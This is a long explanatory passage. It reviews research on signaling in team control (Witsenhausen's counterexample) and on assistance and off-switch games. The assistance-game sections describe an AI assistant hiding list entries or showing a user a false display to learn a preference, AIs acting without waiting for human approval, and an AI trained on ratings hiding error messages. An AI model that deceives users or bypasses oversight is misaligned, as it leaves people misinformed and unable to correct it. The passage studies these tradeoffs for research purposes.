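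Grover and colleagues give an example with k = 0.01 and σ = 500, where the best linear policy has a cost of nearly 1. A nonlinear policy that uses positions about 9.92 units apart has a cost of 0.00089, less than a thousandth of the linear policy's cost.

Nonlinear signaling can beat the best linear policy by an unlimited factor, but the amount it saves is limited. The arm can always take its reading at face value and miss by exactly the noise, which gives a mean squared error equal to the noise variance, or one squared centimeter in this example. No code can therefore save more than that, even if it improves on the best linear policy by a factor of a thousand.

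Grover and colleagues also asked how far quantized policies are from the unknown optimum. They proved a lower bound on the cost of any pair of policies and compared it with the cost of regular grids. In the example with σ = 500, the bound is 0.00032, so the grid's cost is less than three times the optimum. They found numerically that the ratio of the grid's cost to the bound is at most 8 for all values of k and σ. They also studied a version in which each party handles a vector of numbers. The person moves the vector to the nearest point of a lattice, a regular grid in several dimensions, and the cost again stays within a constant factor of the optimum, whatever the vector's length.

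The factor-of-8 guarantee is strong because it covers an unlimited range of problems, but it is weak for any single problem. For σ = 5 and k = 0.2, a policy with a cost far below 0.1669 could still exist. This is unlikely because several different searches ended up near the same cost, but they could all have missed the same unusual policy.

### Where linear policies are best

The exact threshold for k that Lu and Li published in October 2026 comes from a short formula. At or above this threshold, k_c, the optimal policy pair is not only linear but also unique. To find it for σ above ½, solve

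σ²q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1

for the number q between 0 and 1, and then compute

k_c = (2 − q)√(1 − q²).

For σ = 5 this gives q ≈ 0.0194 and the threshold of about 1.98 mentioned earlier. The threshold is about 1.57 for σ = 1 and 1.88 for σ = 2. When σ is ½ or less, linear policies are always best, because the starting positions are so close together relative to the noise that rearranging them would never help the arm enough to justify the effort.

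A threshold of 1.98 is surprisingly high. Since the effort weight is k², pushing has to be penalized almost four times as heavily as missing before a linear policy is best. The 2020 paper *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies of the Witsenhausen Counterexample* treats σ = 5 and k = 1 as a case where linear policies are optimal. Its computed policies for that case were linear, but by Lu and Li's theorem they aren't optimal.

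The proof shows how both results could come about. Suppose the best linear policy moves the gripper to αx. The team can change its plan for starting points beyond some very distant T. The person puts all of these at a single position cT, slightly farther out than T, and the arm treats any reading near cT as exactly cT. This improves on the linear policy if c meets two conditions:

- c > √(α² + 1/σ²), so that ordinary starting points produce readings near cT even more rarely than x exceeds T.
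- (c − 1)² < 1 − α, so that the push costs less than the linear policy loses at such distances.

For σ = 5 and k = 1, α is about 0.9985, and any c between roughly 1.02 and 1.04 works. The margin is only a percent or two of T and must be well above the noise, so T must be hundreds of centimeters, or dozens of standard deviations. The gain from this change is so small that no ordinary numerical search would detect it.

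Lu and Li then prove the converse, that the linear policy beats all others if no such c exists. Their proof uses a result by Wu and Verdú, who rewrote the problem as choosing a distribution for the gripper's new position. The aim is to minimize the sum of the effort of transporting the original distribution into the new one and the arm's estimation error. At or above the threshold, a Gaussian distribution gives a lower total than any alternative. Lu and Li's own searches fit the theorem but also show how small the gains can be. They found an improvement on the best linear policy at 39 of the 106 points they tested below the boundary and at none of the 86 points above it.

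### Why no finite staircase is exactly right

Lu and Li prove that below the boundary, no optimal policy for the person is "tame", which is a stronger result than nonlinearity. Roughly, a function is tame if every condition on it that uses ordinary arithmetic and comparisons splits the number line into finitely many pieces. Polynomials are tame, and so is a staircase with finitely many sloped steps. The sine function on the whole number line isn't, because it crosses zero infinitely often.

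A tame function eventually moves in only one direction, so if it stays within fixed bounds, it must approach a single value. Lu and Li study the ratio u₀/x, the share of the original distance that the person keeps. Under an optimal policy below the boundary, this ratio keeps varying between two different limits as x grows in either direction.

This rules out every policy in the table above as an exact solution. It also rules out an infinite staircase with evenly spaced steps, because u₀/x would approach 1. No tame formula with a finite number of adjustable constants can reproduce an optimal policy exactly either.

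The theorem concerns exact representation. *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies in Decentralized Stochastic Control* (2015) proves that quantized policies, which are finite staircases, can come as close to the optimal cost as one likes if they have enough output levels. The proof covers Witsenhausen's problem. The irregular behavior occurs far from the middle, where the gripper almost never starts, so it has little effect on the cost. When Mehmetoglu and colleagues went from four steps on each side to five, the cost fell by only 0.0000003.

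*Local Optimality of Almost Piecewise-Linear Quantizers for Witsenhausen's Problem* (2016) gives a theoretical reason why searches keep finding sloped steps. It identifies a family of policies with nearly straight, sloped steps that are local minima, meaning no small change to them lowers the cost. As σ grows with kσ = 1, at least one of these policies has a cost below 27.8 times the optimum. A search that only makes small improvements can get stuck in any of the many local minima.

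### How hard is the problem to compute?

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding the optimal policies is NP-complete in a version of the problem where all positions and noise values are whole numbers and can have any probabilities. A fast general method for this version would also give fast methods for many other problems, such as hard scheduling and routing problems, for which no one knows a fast method.

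*On the Inapproximability of the Discrete Witsenhausen Problem* (Olshevsky, 2019) shows that optimal policies are hard even to approximate. With n equally likely starting positions and at most n² equally likely noise values, it is NP-hard to find policies whose cost is within a factor of n^(2−ε) of the optimum, for any ε above zero. For 100 starting positions, that factor can be close to 10,000.

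The proof turns the problem into a network puzzle, which is to give each node a whole number so that linked nodes get different numbers and the average square of the numbers is small. Olshevsky represents each node by a starting position, and the node's number is the distance the person shifts the gripper from there. The possible noise values are half the distances between linked positions. If the person shifts two linked positions by the same amount, noise can push both readings to the same point halfway between them, and the arm can't distinguish the two starting positions. The construction penalizes misses so heavily that this ambiguity must never occur. The person therefore has to use different shifts for linked positions, and finding the set of shifts with the smallest average square solves the puzzle.

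This construction depends on specially designed noise, and Olshevsky notes that such results imply nothing about the original Gaussian problem. But they make it very unlikely that a general method exists for solving problems of this type. A designer with an unusual sensor can't expect software to find a near-optimal code in every case, even when both parties choose from a short list of moves.

### Longer chains

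Many shared systems involve more than two decisions. Suppose the person pushes first, a motor in the arm's shoulder then adjusts the gripper's position, and a motor in the wrist makes the final correction with no penalty for effort. Each motor has its own noisy sensor and gets no data from the person or the other motor. The shoulder motor has to interpret the person's push and, with the same movement, put the gripper in a position that the wrist's sensor can read.

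Zhu and Başar studied such chains in November 2026. They restricted everyone except the last controller to linear policies, which makes the best cost much easier to compute. For three controllers, with σ = 5, noise variances of 1 and k = 0.2 for both the person and the shoulder, they found three strategies that no small change improves:

- In "relay", the person moves the gripper about 49% of the way to the middle, and the shoulder corrects by 75% of its reading. The total cost is 0.90.
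- In "cancel", the person moves it 95% of the way and leaves little for the motors to do. The cost is 0.958.
- In "defer", the person and the shoulder each correct about 5%, and the wrist does the rest as well as it can. The cost is also 0.958.

Relay works because the person and the shoulder share the effort of reducing the uncertainty. The person cuts the standard deviation of the gripper's position from 5 to about 2.5, and the shoulder cuts it to about 1, even though each of its corrections adds some sensor noise to the position. But relay is best only when σ is between about 4.68 and 5.31. Cancel is best below that range, and defer is best above it.

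As σ passes 5.31, the person's best policy jumps from moving the gripper a large part of the way to hardly moving it at all, because the two strategies are separate local minima and the lower of the two changes at that value. Relay also stops being the best strategy if the variance of the shoulder sensor's noise doubles, or if the team attaches a weight of just 0.011 to the squared distance after the person's push, compared with 1 for the final miss. A slight change in the task could therefore make a partner's learned expectation of relay wrong.

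Zhu and Başar found these three strategies numerically and didn't prove that there are no others. They proved that for chains of any fixed length, linear signaling becomes useless as σ grows, because the best linear policy ends up with the same cost as leaving everything to the last controller. Nonlinear policies again do far better. If the person uses +4 and −4 and the shoulder does nothing, the wrist's problem is exactly the two-party problem from before, and the cost is below 0.3742, less than half the cost of relay.

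### Is it only a toy?

Grover and colleagues recount that the control theorist John Doyle asked whether the counterexample is relevant at all. His doubt came from Rotkowitz's result that linear policies are optimal when the team minimizes a worst-case ratio instead of an average cost. That version is easier to solve and needs no assumptions about how x and the noise are distributed. The difficulty of the original problem may not be important if a small change in the definition of success removes it.

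Grover and colleagues reply that the worst-case version prepares for events that can't happen. Engineers usually know roughly how large the noise and the initial disturbance are, but the worst-case ratio ignores this and even allows the two to combine in whatever way hurts the team most. Grover and colleagues add that a limit on the size of the noise is enough to restore the advantage of quantized policies, even if the noise and the initial disturbance can still combine in this way.

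They leave the proof as an exercise, but the argument is short. If the noise never exceeds 1 centimeter, the arm can't confuse positions that are slightly more than 2 centimeters apart. The person never has to push much farther than 1 centimeter to reach one of them, so the cost never rises much above k², wherever the gripper starts. With a linear policy, when x can be very large, either the person pushes the gripper most of the way, which makes the cost large, or the arm follows its reading almost exactly and passes nearly all of the noise on to the gripper. With k = 0.01, the worst-case cost is about 0.0001 for the quantized policy and nearly 1 for the linear one.

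This answers Doyle's question well, because engineers normally know the rough size of a sensor's errors. In *A Vector Version of Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Grover and Sahai also defend the problem as "a useful conceptual bridge" between control, communication and computation. The results on lattices and hardness support that claim about the problem's value for theory.

Neither reply shows that a person and a robot arm should use such a code. In Witsenhausen's problem, each party acts once, the arm's correction carries no penalty, and both know σ, k and the agreed positions exactly. An arm that expected a proportional push would misread the +4/−4 code, and a later section calculates the resulting penalty. Adding an explicit channel also changes the problem, but if the channel is noisy, linear policies still may not be optimal. The counterexample does show that a designer who considers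 only linear policies can miss nearly all of the possible improvement. How much this matters depends on the sensor. If the arm's camera locates the gripper to within a millimeter, even a perfect code can reduce the penalty by at most about 0.01 squared centimeters.

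## What would a well-meaning AI assistant signal, hide or do alone?

An AI assistant with exactly the same goals as its user can still have good reason to hide information from the user or to act without asking first. Both results come from models in which the human and the AI form a team, as in Witsenhausen's problem, but choose among everyday actions such as filtering a list, running a script or waiting for approval.

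### When neither party sees everything

Emmons and colleagues study a partially observable assistance game. At each step, the human and the assistant act, the world moves to a new state, and each party gets its own observation. As in any assistance game, they share a reward that only the human knows at the start. An optimal policy pair earns the highest expected total reward of any pair. A policy is a best response if it earns the highest expected total reward possible given the other party's actual policy, even if that policy is poor.

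Hiding can be defined precisely in the model. An assistant's action is observation-interfering if another available action would have the same effect on the world and on the reward, but would give the human a strictly more informative observation. For example, a reading of 24 degrees is more informative than the word "warm", because a person can work out the word from the number but not the reverse. An assistant that could display either but displays "warm" is interfering.

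An assistant without private information never needs to do this. Suppose it has to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips, on a remote machine with logging switched off. The installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the user skips it and gets 0. If the assistant switches logging on first, the user runs the experiment only after a success, and the average rises to 0.5. The best assistant therefore switches logging on, even though the log exposes its own failures. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in which training on human ratings gave an AI system a reason to hide error messages.

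A general proof shows that if the assistant has no private information, at least one optimal pair of human and assistant policies involves no interfering actions. The human can work out everything the assistant has observed, including what an interfering assistant would have displayed. Displaying more does no harm, because the human can still act as if they had seen only the reduced version.

### Hiding the versions that don't work

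The result changes when the assistant has observed something the user hasn't. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks which versions of CUDA they can install. Only some of the ten versions are available, and only some of those work with the other software on the machine. The assistant observes which versions are compatible, and it can remove entries from the list the user sees but can't write a message. The user picks a version from the list and gets a reward of 1 if it works.

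If the full list has three entries and only one works, the user succeeds a third of the time. If the assistant removes every incompatible version, the user always succeeds, even without knowing that it did so. Every optimal policy pair in this game includes interfering actions.

Forbidding the assistant to hide entries gives the user more data about availability but can still leave them worse off, because it takes away the assistant's only means of reporting compatibility. An assistant that always shows everything produces the same list whatever it has observed about compatibility. This is consistent with the rule in decision theory that free information never makes the expected outcome worse for someone who decides alone, since they can always ignore it. That rule assumes that the source of the information is fixed, but here the meaning of the list depends on the assistant's policy.

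Emmons and colleagues therefore add a second definition, which compares whole policies and assumes that the human knows which policy the assistant uses. The full list shows which versions are available, while the filtered list shows which are both available and compatible. Nobody could work out either list from the other, so filtering is not interference at the policy level.

By this definition, every game has at least one optimal pair without interference. If an optimal pair includes an interfering policy, the team can switch to a more informative policy with the same effects on the world. The human then discards the extra detail, randomizing if necessary, and acts exactly as before. Choosing the optimal policy that leaves the human least uncertain about the state ensures that these replacements end. So the rule about free information still holds in a team, as long as it applies to policies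 and the human is willing to adapt.

The definition of interference covers more than what people usually call hiding. For example, an assistant that has detected that a door is locked could show the user by rattling the handle, which would have no other effect. Under the definition, the assistant interferes if it doesn't rattle the handle.

The assistant doesn't need even a single interfering action if it has an explicit channel with enough capacity for everything it observes. It can then show all the available versions and add which ones work. Emmons and colleagues caution that messages take up the user's time and that the user may not understand them. In this example one short sentence would be enough, so the example fits an interface with little room for messages better than a chat assistant.

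### What the user ends up believing

Hiding entries doesn't have to give the human false beliefs. A person's beliefs are calibrated if, among all the claims they consider 70% likely, about 70% are true. Emmons and colleagues prove that a human who knows the game and the assistant's policy can always form calibrated beliefs about the world, even while the assistant interferes. The human applies Bayes' rule, treating the policy as part of how observations arise. If the assistant changes its policy between rounds, the human also needs to know how it changes. If the human is unsure of the policy, a calibrated guess about it is enough.

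Suppose that half of all CUDA versions are available and half of those are compatible. An informed user who notices that version 11 is missing from the list should think there is about a two-thirds chance that it is unavailable, because half of all versions are unavailable and the assistant removes about another quarter that are available but incompatible. A naive reader is certain that it is unavailable. Both install a version that works, so the difference does not affect the reward. It could matter outside the model, for example if the naive reader tells a colleague that version 11 no longer exists.

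### A false choice that reveals a preference

An assistant may also interfere to learn something. Suppose a user wants to run a job on one of two computers with ordinary processors (CPUs), one made by Intel and the other by AMD. The user cares a little about the brand, and much more about whether a computer specializes in graphics processors (GPUs). The assistant has observed neither preference, and it will later have to choose between a GPU and a CPU computer for the user. Choosing the right brand now is worth 1, and choosing the right type later is worth 10.

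If the assistant describes both computers correctly, the user picks the preferred brand and gets a reward of 1, but the assistant doesn't learn whether the user prefers GPU machines. If both types are equally likely to be the user's favorite, the assistant's later guess is worth 5 on average, for a total of 6. If the assistant instead makes one of the computers look like a GPU machine, the user's pick reveals this more important preference. The user gets the preferred brand only half the time, which is worth 0.5 on average, but the assistant's later choice is worth the full 10, for a total of 10.5.

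This display interferes at the policy level too. The theorem about policies still holds because there is another optimal pair, in which the assistant displays the truth and the user picks the left computer to mean "I prefer GPUs". That pair also earns 10.5. Emmons and colleagues consider it implausible, since the user would have to ignore their brand preference to follow a prearranged code, though people do sometimes accept a worse immediate result to teach a machine, as the next section describes. The guarantee that an optimal assistant need not interfere therefore depends on the user being willing to play an unnatural strategy. If the user naively picks whatever is best right now, the assistant's best response is the false display.

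An explicit channel from the user to the assistant removes the problem. The user states the preference, the assistant displays the truth, and the total is 11.

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a user who knows the policy stays calibrated. If half of the displayed GPU computers are real, that user gives each display a 50% chance of being true and still does best by picking the preferred type. But a user who doesn't know the policy believes every display and is wrong half the time. The false choice is much harder to defend than the filtered list because it works by showing the user something untrue.

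### A user who makes mistakes

Hiding information can help an error-prone user even when neither party has private information. Suppose a user must run a command with one of two flags. The wrong flag is worth 0, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show the full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which gives only which flag is right. A user who sees only the summary expects the right flag to be worth 4 on average.

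Emmons and colleagues use the Boltzmann model of human error, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(β × expected value). A larger β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, the short summary gives

4 × e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.93,

and the full page gives

½ × 7 × e⁷/(e⁷ + 1) + ½ × 1 × e/(e + 1) ≈ 3.86.

With the summary, the user picks the right flag 98% of the time. With the full page, they almost always pick the right flag when it is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1. The summary makes every decision look moderately important, which in this case reduces the value lost to mistakes.

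The advantage is small and depends on β. At β = 0.5 the full page is better (3.71 against 3.52). The paper also motivates the example by noting that people are more likely to misread a long page, but the formula doesn't include page length. Users in the model make more mistakes with the full page only because it shows them when little is at stake. Emmons and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether real users behave this way.

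### How much should an assistant hide?

Filtering a list can also remove things the user had good reason to choose. Emmons and colleagues measured this tradeoff in a simulated shopping task with five products. Each product has two scores, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The user sees the first score of every product, and the assistant sees the second score of some of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, and the user then picks among the rest with Boltzmann errors. The assistant's best rule is to hide the products with the lowest second scores, counting any score it hasn't seen as 0.5.

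The simulations used 30,000 trials per setting. One set varied β from 0.01 to 100, with the assistant seeing two scores. The other varied the number of scores it saw from zero to five. An almost random user did best when the assistant hid four of the five products, making the decision itself. For more accurate users, the assistant had to balance what hiding conveyed against what it destroyed. When the assistant saw no scores, hiding products only did harm. The more scores it saw, the more products it should hide.

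The exact averages are easy to calculate for two extreme users, a careful one who always picks the highest visible score and one who picks at random:

| Products hidden | Careful user, AI sees no scores | Careful user, AI sees 2 | Careful user, AI sees 5 | Random user, AI sees 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 | 1.08 |
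| 3 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 | 1.21 |

With two scores, the assistant should hide one product from a careful user, and the gain is less than 2%. When the assistant sees all five scores, a careful user would average 1.48 if it could report them. Hiding products achieves a little more than half of the improvement from full communication.

### Acting without asking

Private information also affects whether an AI should leave a decision to a person. In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, an AI can take an action, switch itself off, or wait. If it waits, the human either approves the action or switches the AI off. When the human has all the relevant information and makes no mistakes, the AI loses nothing by waiting. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), each party observes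 only part of the situation. The two still share one payoff and play a single round, and waiting carries no penalty.

In the main example, a user wants to delete some files. Their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, which the AI can't see. The AI has obtained a script that is either legacy code or modern code, which the user can't see. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the script has these payoffs:

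| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and approve on version 2.0, where it is +2. The expected payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The team does better if the AI runs legacy code at once and waits only with modern code, which gives (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the only optimal pair of policies. If the two could tell each other everything, they would run the script only when it fits the computer, for an expected payoff of 2.

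The whole gain of 0.75 comes from acting on private information. The AI gets +3 for running legacy code on version 1.0, which the user would have refused. Signaling contributes nothing, because the user would refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0 whatever they inferred from the wait. Garber and colleagues describe waiting as implicit communication because a user who knows the AI's policy can infer from it that the code is modern. But the AI's best policy is the same for a user who never makes this inference, so by the audience test from the first section the wait is only a leak. The remaining 0.25 is lost when legacy code runs on version 2.0, and the team can avoid this loss only with a message.

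### When the wait itself is the message

The appendix of the same paper contains a game in which the wait does matter. The person and the AI each see one setting, which is equally likely to be 1 or 2. An action is worth 2 if the settings differ and −1 if they match. In one optimal pair of strategies, the AI acts when it sees 1 and waits when it sees 2. When the AI waits, a person who sees 1 approves the action, because the settings must differ, and a person who sees 2 switches the AI off. The average payoff is 0.75. A person who ignored the wait would always approve, because the action is worth 0.5 on average without further information. The team could then get at most 0.5, which is 0.25 less than when the person reads the wait correctly.

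*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a more realistic case. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors detect that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see from the floor. The grab is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is unsound, so the grab looks worthwhile to them, at +49 on average.

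Asking the operator lowers the payoff by 100. If the operator treats questions as routine, they will approve, so the robot gains nothing by asking. It goes ahead without asking, and the stack will probably fall. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, the operator will stop it if they mind a fallen stack enough to intervene. The robot puts the chance of that at 50%, so this understanding is worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per proposal on average.

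All of this gain comes from signaling, unlike in the file-deletion game. But Tong's robot can only go ahead or ask. If it could also cancel the grab by itself, as the AI in Garber and colleagues' game can, the signal would probably be worth less.

People who ignore what a wait conveys can do worse with better information. Garber and colleagues give an example where such a person earns an average of 1/2 with a coarse view of the situation and 1/3 with a detailed one. With the coarse view, the person approves two kinds of case together, and the AI switches itself off when the action would be bad. The detailed view shows that one kind is bad on average, so the person rejects it, even though the AI could have screened out its bad instances. An assistant would therefore have a reason to withhold the detail, much like the assistants that interfere in the earlier examples. Garber and colleagues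 support this model of people with experiments in which players who couldn't coordinate beforehand thought only one or two steps ahead about each other. Finding the optimal pair is also NP-complete in general, even in a single round.

### Why more communication can mean less waiting

If the person has observed everything the AI has, the AI can always wait without loss. If the AI has observed everything the person has, it never needs to wait. But Garber and colleagues show that giving the person more information, or the AI less, does not always make the AI wait more.

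In a variant of the file-deletion game with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, a user who sees only the first digit should approve only on 2.0, and the AI should always wait, for an average payoff of 1. If the user sees the full version number, always waiting yields 7/6, but the team gets 4/3 if the AI runs one type of code immediately and waits for the user on the other. In another example, a bug-fixing assistant that can't tell "some" bugs from "many" acts alone in both cases. Once an upgrade lets it tell them apart, it acts alone only when there are many.

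Messages can have the same effect. In a rescaled version of one of the paper's examples, the AI observes A1, A2 or A3 and the person observes B1, B2, B3 or B4. All twelve combinations are equally likely, and acting has these payoffs:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| B2 | −10 | +5 | −1 |
| B3 | −10 | −10 | +1.5 |
| B4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

(The original has the equivalent of +1 instead of +1.5, which leaves two policies tied once the AI can send messages.) Without messages, the AI should always wait. The person then approves only at B4, and the average payoff is 30/12 = 2.5. Acting alone on A3 would lower the average to 2.46.

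If the AI can attach one of two messages when it waits, it should use one for A1 and the other for A2, because confusing them would greatly reduce the team's payoff. If it also waited on A3, it would have to reuse a message, for instance the one for A2. The person would then approve at B2, where A3 lowers the payoff by 1, and refuse at B3, where A3 would raise it by 1.5. Acting alone on A3 gives a slightly higher average payoff, 3.29 instead of 3.25. So the extra message raises the team's payoff, and the AI waits two-thirds of the time instead of always. With a third message, the AI can always wait and report exactly what it has observed, which raises the average to 3.46.

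The same payoff structure works when A3 is much more common than A1 and A2, as long as the payoffs are rescaled to match. One additional message can then move the AI from always waiting to almost never waiting. The effect also depends on who sends the message. In another of the paper's games, the AI waits in a fifth of cases without any messages and in two-fifths when the person can send one bit.

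Allowing more messages between the user and the AI never lowers the best possible payoff. But even with unlimited messages, it remains open who should decide, because either one can inform the other equally well. In the file-deletion game, the AI could report the type of code and let the user choose, or the user could report the version and let the AI choose. Both arrangements yield a payoff of 2, so a designer who cares about the off switch has to choose between them for reasons other than the payoff.

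### How much depends on the assumptions?

The most important assumption is that the AI has exactly the person's payoffs. Suppose the user's version 1.0 computer holds the only copies of the files, so that a successful deletion there is worth −5 instead of +3. An AI that still used the old payoffs and ran legacy code immediately would lower the average to −0.25. If it always waited, the user would refuse on version 1.0, and the average would stay at 1. Garber and colleagues make a similar point when they ask why anyone should worry about an optimal AI that doesn't defer. A payoff function may leave out some of what the person cares about, so a policy that maximizes it may not be best for them.

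Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, responds by ranking the AI's objectives: waiting for the human, keeping the off switch working, truthfulness, caution about irreversible effects and, last, usefulness. The weights are far enough apart that no gain in usefulness can outweigh a failure to wait, so the AI always waits, whatever either party has observed. In the file-deletion game, this rule lowers the team's payoff by 0.75 if the AI can't send messages. If it can, the team loses nothing, because even the low-ranked goal of usefulness gives the AI a reason to report the type of code. Nayebi also proves that deferring and being beneficial are logically independent. An AI that always waits can still do harm if the person approves bad actions.

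*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) analyzes games between an attacker and a defender. An informed AI can leave the defender worse off even if it shares the defender's objective, because the attacker anticipates what the AI will reveal and adapts. In some of these games, the defender benefits only if the AI discloses information selectively rather than in full.

The file-deletion game also makes the simplifying assumption that answering a question takes none of the human's attention. If each question reduced the payoff by 1, always waiting would be worth 0 and the mixed policy 1.25, so the case for acting alone would be stronger. *The Oversight Game* (2025) assumes that human oversight is limited and studies when to use it, without trying to infer the human's preferences.

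The models also assume that each party knows the other's policy. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) allows for a human who makes errors and signals to the robot through a record of past choices, but it assumes both sides know the game's parameters. An AI with the wrong model of the person can be hard to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a robot takes human actions at face value and the person has no action that would correct it in time.

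Repetition could help, because partners can learn a convention they didn't start with. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a human with private preferences and an assistant to each learn a near-optimal policy over many rounds. The guarantee holds only if the human also learns in a suitable way.

Tong studies repeated rounds with less cooperative learners. An operator who ignores the robot's questions may learn from accidents instead. A grab from the broken shelf drops or topples something 90% of the time, which never happens with a sound shelf, so the operator needs about 1.1 grabs from the broken one on average to recognize the hazard. The robot can also ask even though the operator will approve this time. If the operator reflects on the question afterward, they will intervene from the next round on. This is better than never asking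 if the chance that the operator minds a fallen stack is above about 12%, and the threshold is slightly higher if the team discounts the future. Tong leaves open how best to combine the two approaches. An operator who has already approved several harmless questions may not reflect on the next one.

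## How do people signal to machines through their actions?

In an assistance game, only the human knows the goal, so the human always has something to signal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced these games in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) to study how a machine could learn a person's goal by watching their actions. The usual method at the time, inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that people act efficiently, so it looks for the goal that would make their actions efficient. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues objected that acting efficiently is often a poor way to teach. For example, someone who makes a quick cup of coffee doesn't show a watching robot where the backup supplies are.

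### A small loss that teaches

They used an example about office supplies to prove that acting efficiently isn't always a person's best policy. The person makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot sees this choice, then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Only the person knows θ, and the robot starts by treating all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

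Suppose θ is 0.49. An efficient person makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot can infer only that θ is below 0.5, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each item, worth 1.00 in total, the robot infers that they value both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each lowers the value of the person's items by 0.02 and raises the value of the robot's by 4.1.

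In the optimal policy pair, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). An efficient person would do this only when θ is exactly 0.5. Outside that range, the robot can already learn enough from the efficient choice. Averaged over all values of θ, signaling raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3, and nearly all of this gain comes from the few cases where the person is close to indifferent.

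The gain can be larger when the robot has more to learn. In simulations, a person steered a robot around a map with several rewarding areas, and the robot then had to act alone. An efficient demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. A teaching demonstrator also visited the other good area. Over 500 randomly chosen sets of rewards, robots learned more from teaching on all three measures. They learned best when their software assumed that people are fairly but not perfectly efficient. If the software assumes perfection, many different goals lead to the same predicted path, and the person can't show the robot which goal they have.

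### A code that both parties use

If people act to teach a robot, the robot should interpret their actions as teaching. But then people should take this interpretation into account when they choose what to do, the robot should allow for that too, and so on. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) looked for an equilibrium, a pair of policies at which this regress stops. There, the person chooses well given how the robot interprets actions, and that interpretation is correct given the person's choices.

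Fisac and colleagues write Q(a, θ) for the total reward the team can expect if a person with goal θ takes action a. The person makes errors according to the Boltzmann model from the previous section, with Q as the expected value. After seeing a, the robot multiplies its earlier probability for each goal by the probability of a under that goal, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The definition is circular because Q depends on the help the robot will give after this update. They therefore start at the last step of the task and work backward, finding a matching policy and interpretation at each step.

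A simplified version of the robot arm illustrates such an equilibrium. The person is equally likely to want the cup or the tissues. A straight push on the joystick has no penalty and suits both goals. A push to the left is a detour with a penalty of 1 and makes sense only for the cup. The right object is worth 10 and the wrong one is worth 0. The arm can also wait for a second push that reveals the goal, but the delay lowers the value of the right object to 7.

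If people always make the free push, the arm learns nothing from it and should wait, for a payoff of 7. Now suppose that people push left for the cup and straight for the tissues, and the software interprets pushes this way. The payoff is 9 for the cup and 10 for the tissues, or 9.5 on average, and neither party can gain by changing its policy alone. The costly push reveals that the goal is the cup. The free push becomes informative too, since a person who wanted the cup would not have made it. (A code with a costly push to the right for the tissues would work equally well, which is a problem for a later section.)

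Fisac and colleagues found signals of this kind in a simulated kitchen. The person wants soup, but the robot initially assigns a high probability to salad. In the second turn the person waits, whereas someone who wanted salad would have preferred to add spinach. A robot designed to interpret the person's actions as teaching infers from the wait that the goal is soup. A robot using standard inverse reinforcement learning gets the recipe wrong after observing the same actions.

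With four possible recipes and a fairly reliable simulated person (β = 5), teams that used the equilibrium made the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% when the person acted as if the robot had nothing to learn and the robot used standard inverse reinforcement learning. With a much more erratic person (β = 1), the figures were 29% and 24%, because signals help little when the person's errors obscure them.

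Such equilibria were hard to compute at first. Earlier methods searched through every code that assigns one of the person's actions to each possible goal. With four actions and six recipes as goals, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 codes at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this search. Because the person has all the information, a program can calculate their best action for each goal separately once the robot's plan is fixed. In a cooking task with three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11.

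Their solutions also include waiting as a signal. In one task the goal is either a sandwich or tomato soup, both of which need bread and meat. The robot starts with the meat. A person who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Waiting would be wasteful for someone cooking alone, but here it signals a sandwich, whereas preparing bread could have meant either dish.

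### Do real people teach?

The people in these kitchens are simulated, and they teach because the researchers' equations make them. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) tested whether real people also teach through their actions. They recruited 60 people online to move through a grid with three possible goal squares. One group earned a bonus for reaching the right square, while the other group's bonus depended on how well a partner did after seeing their route.

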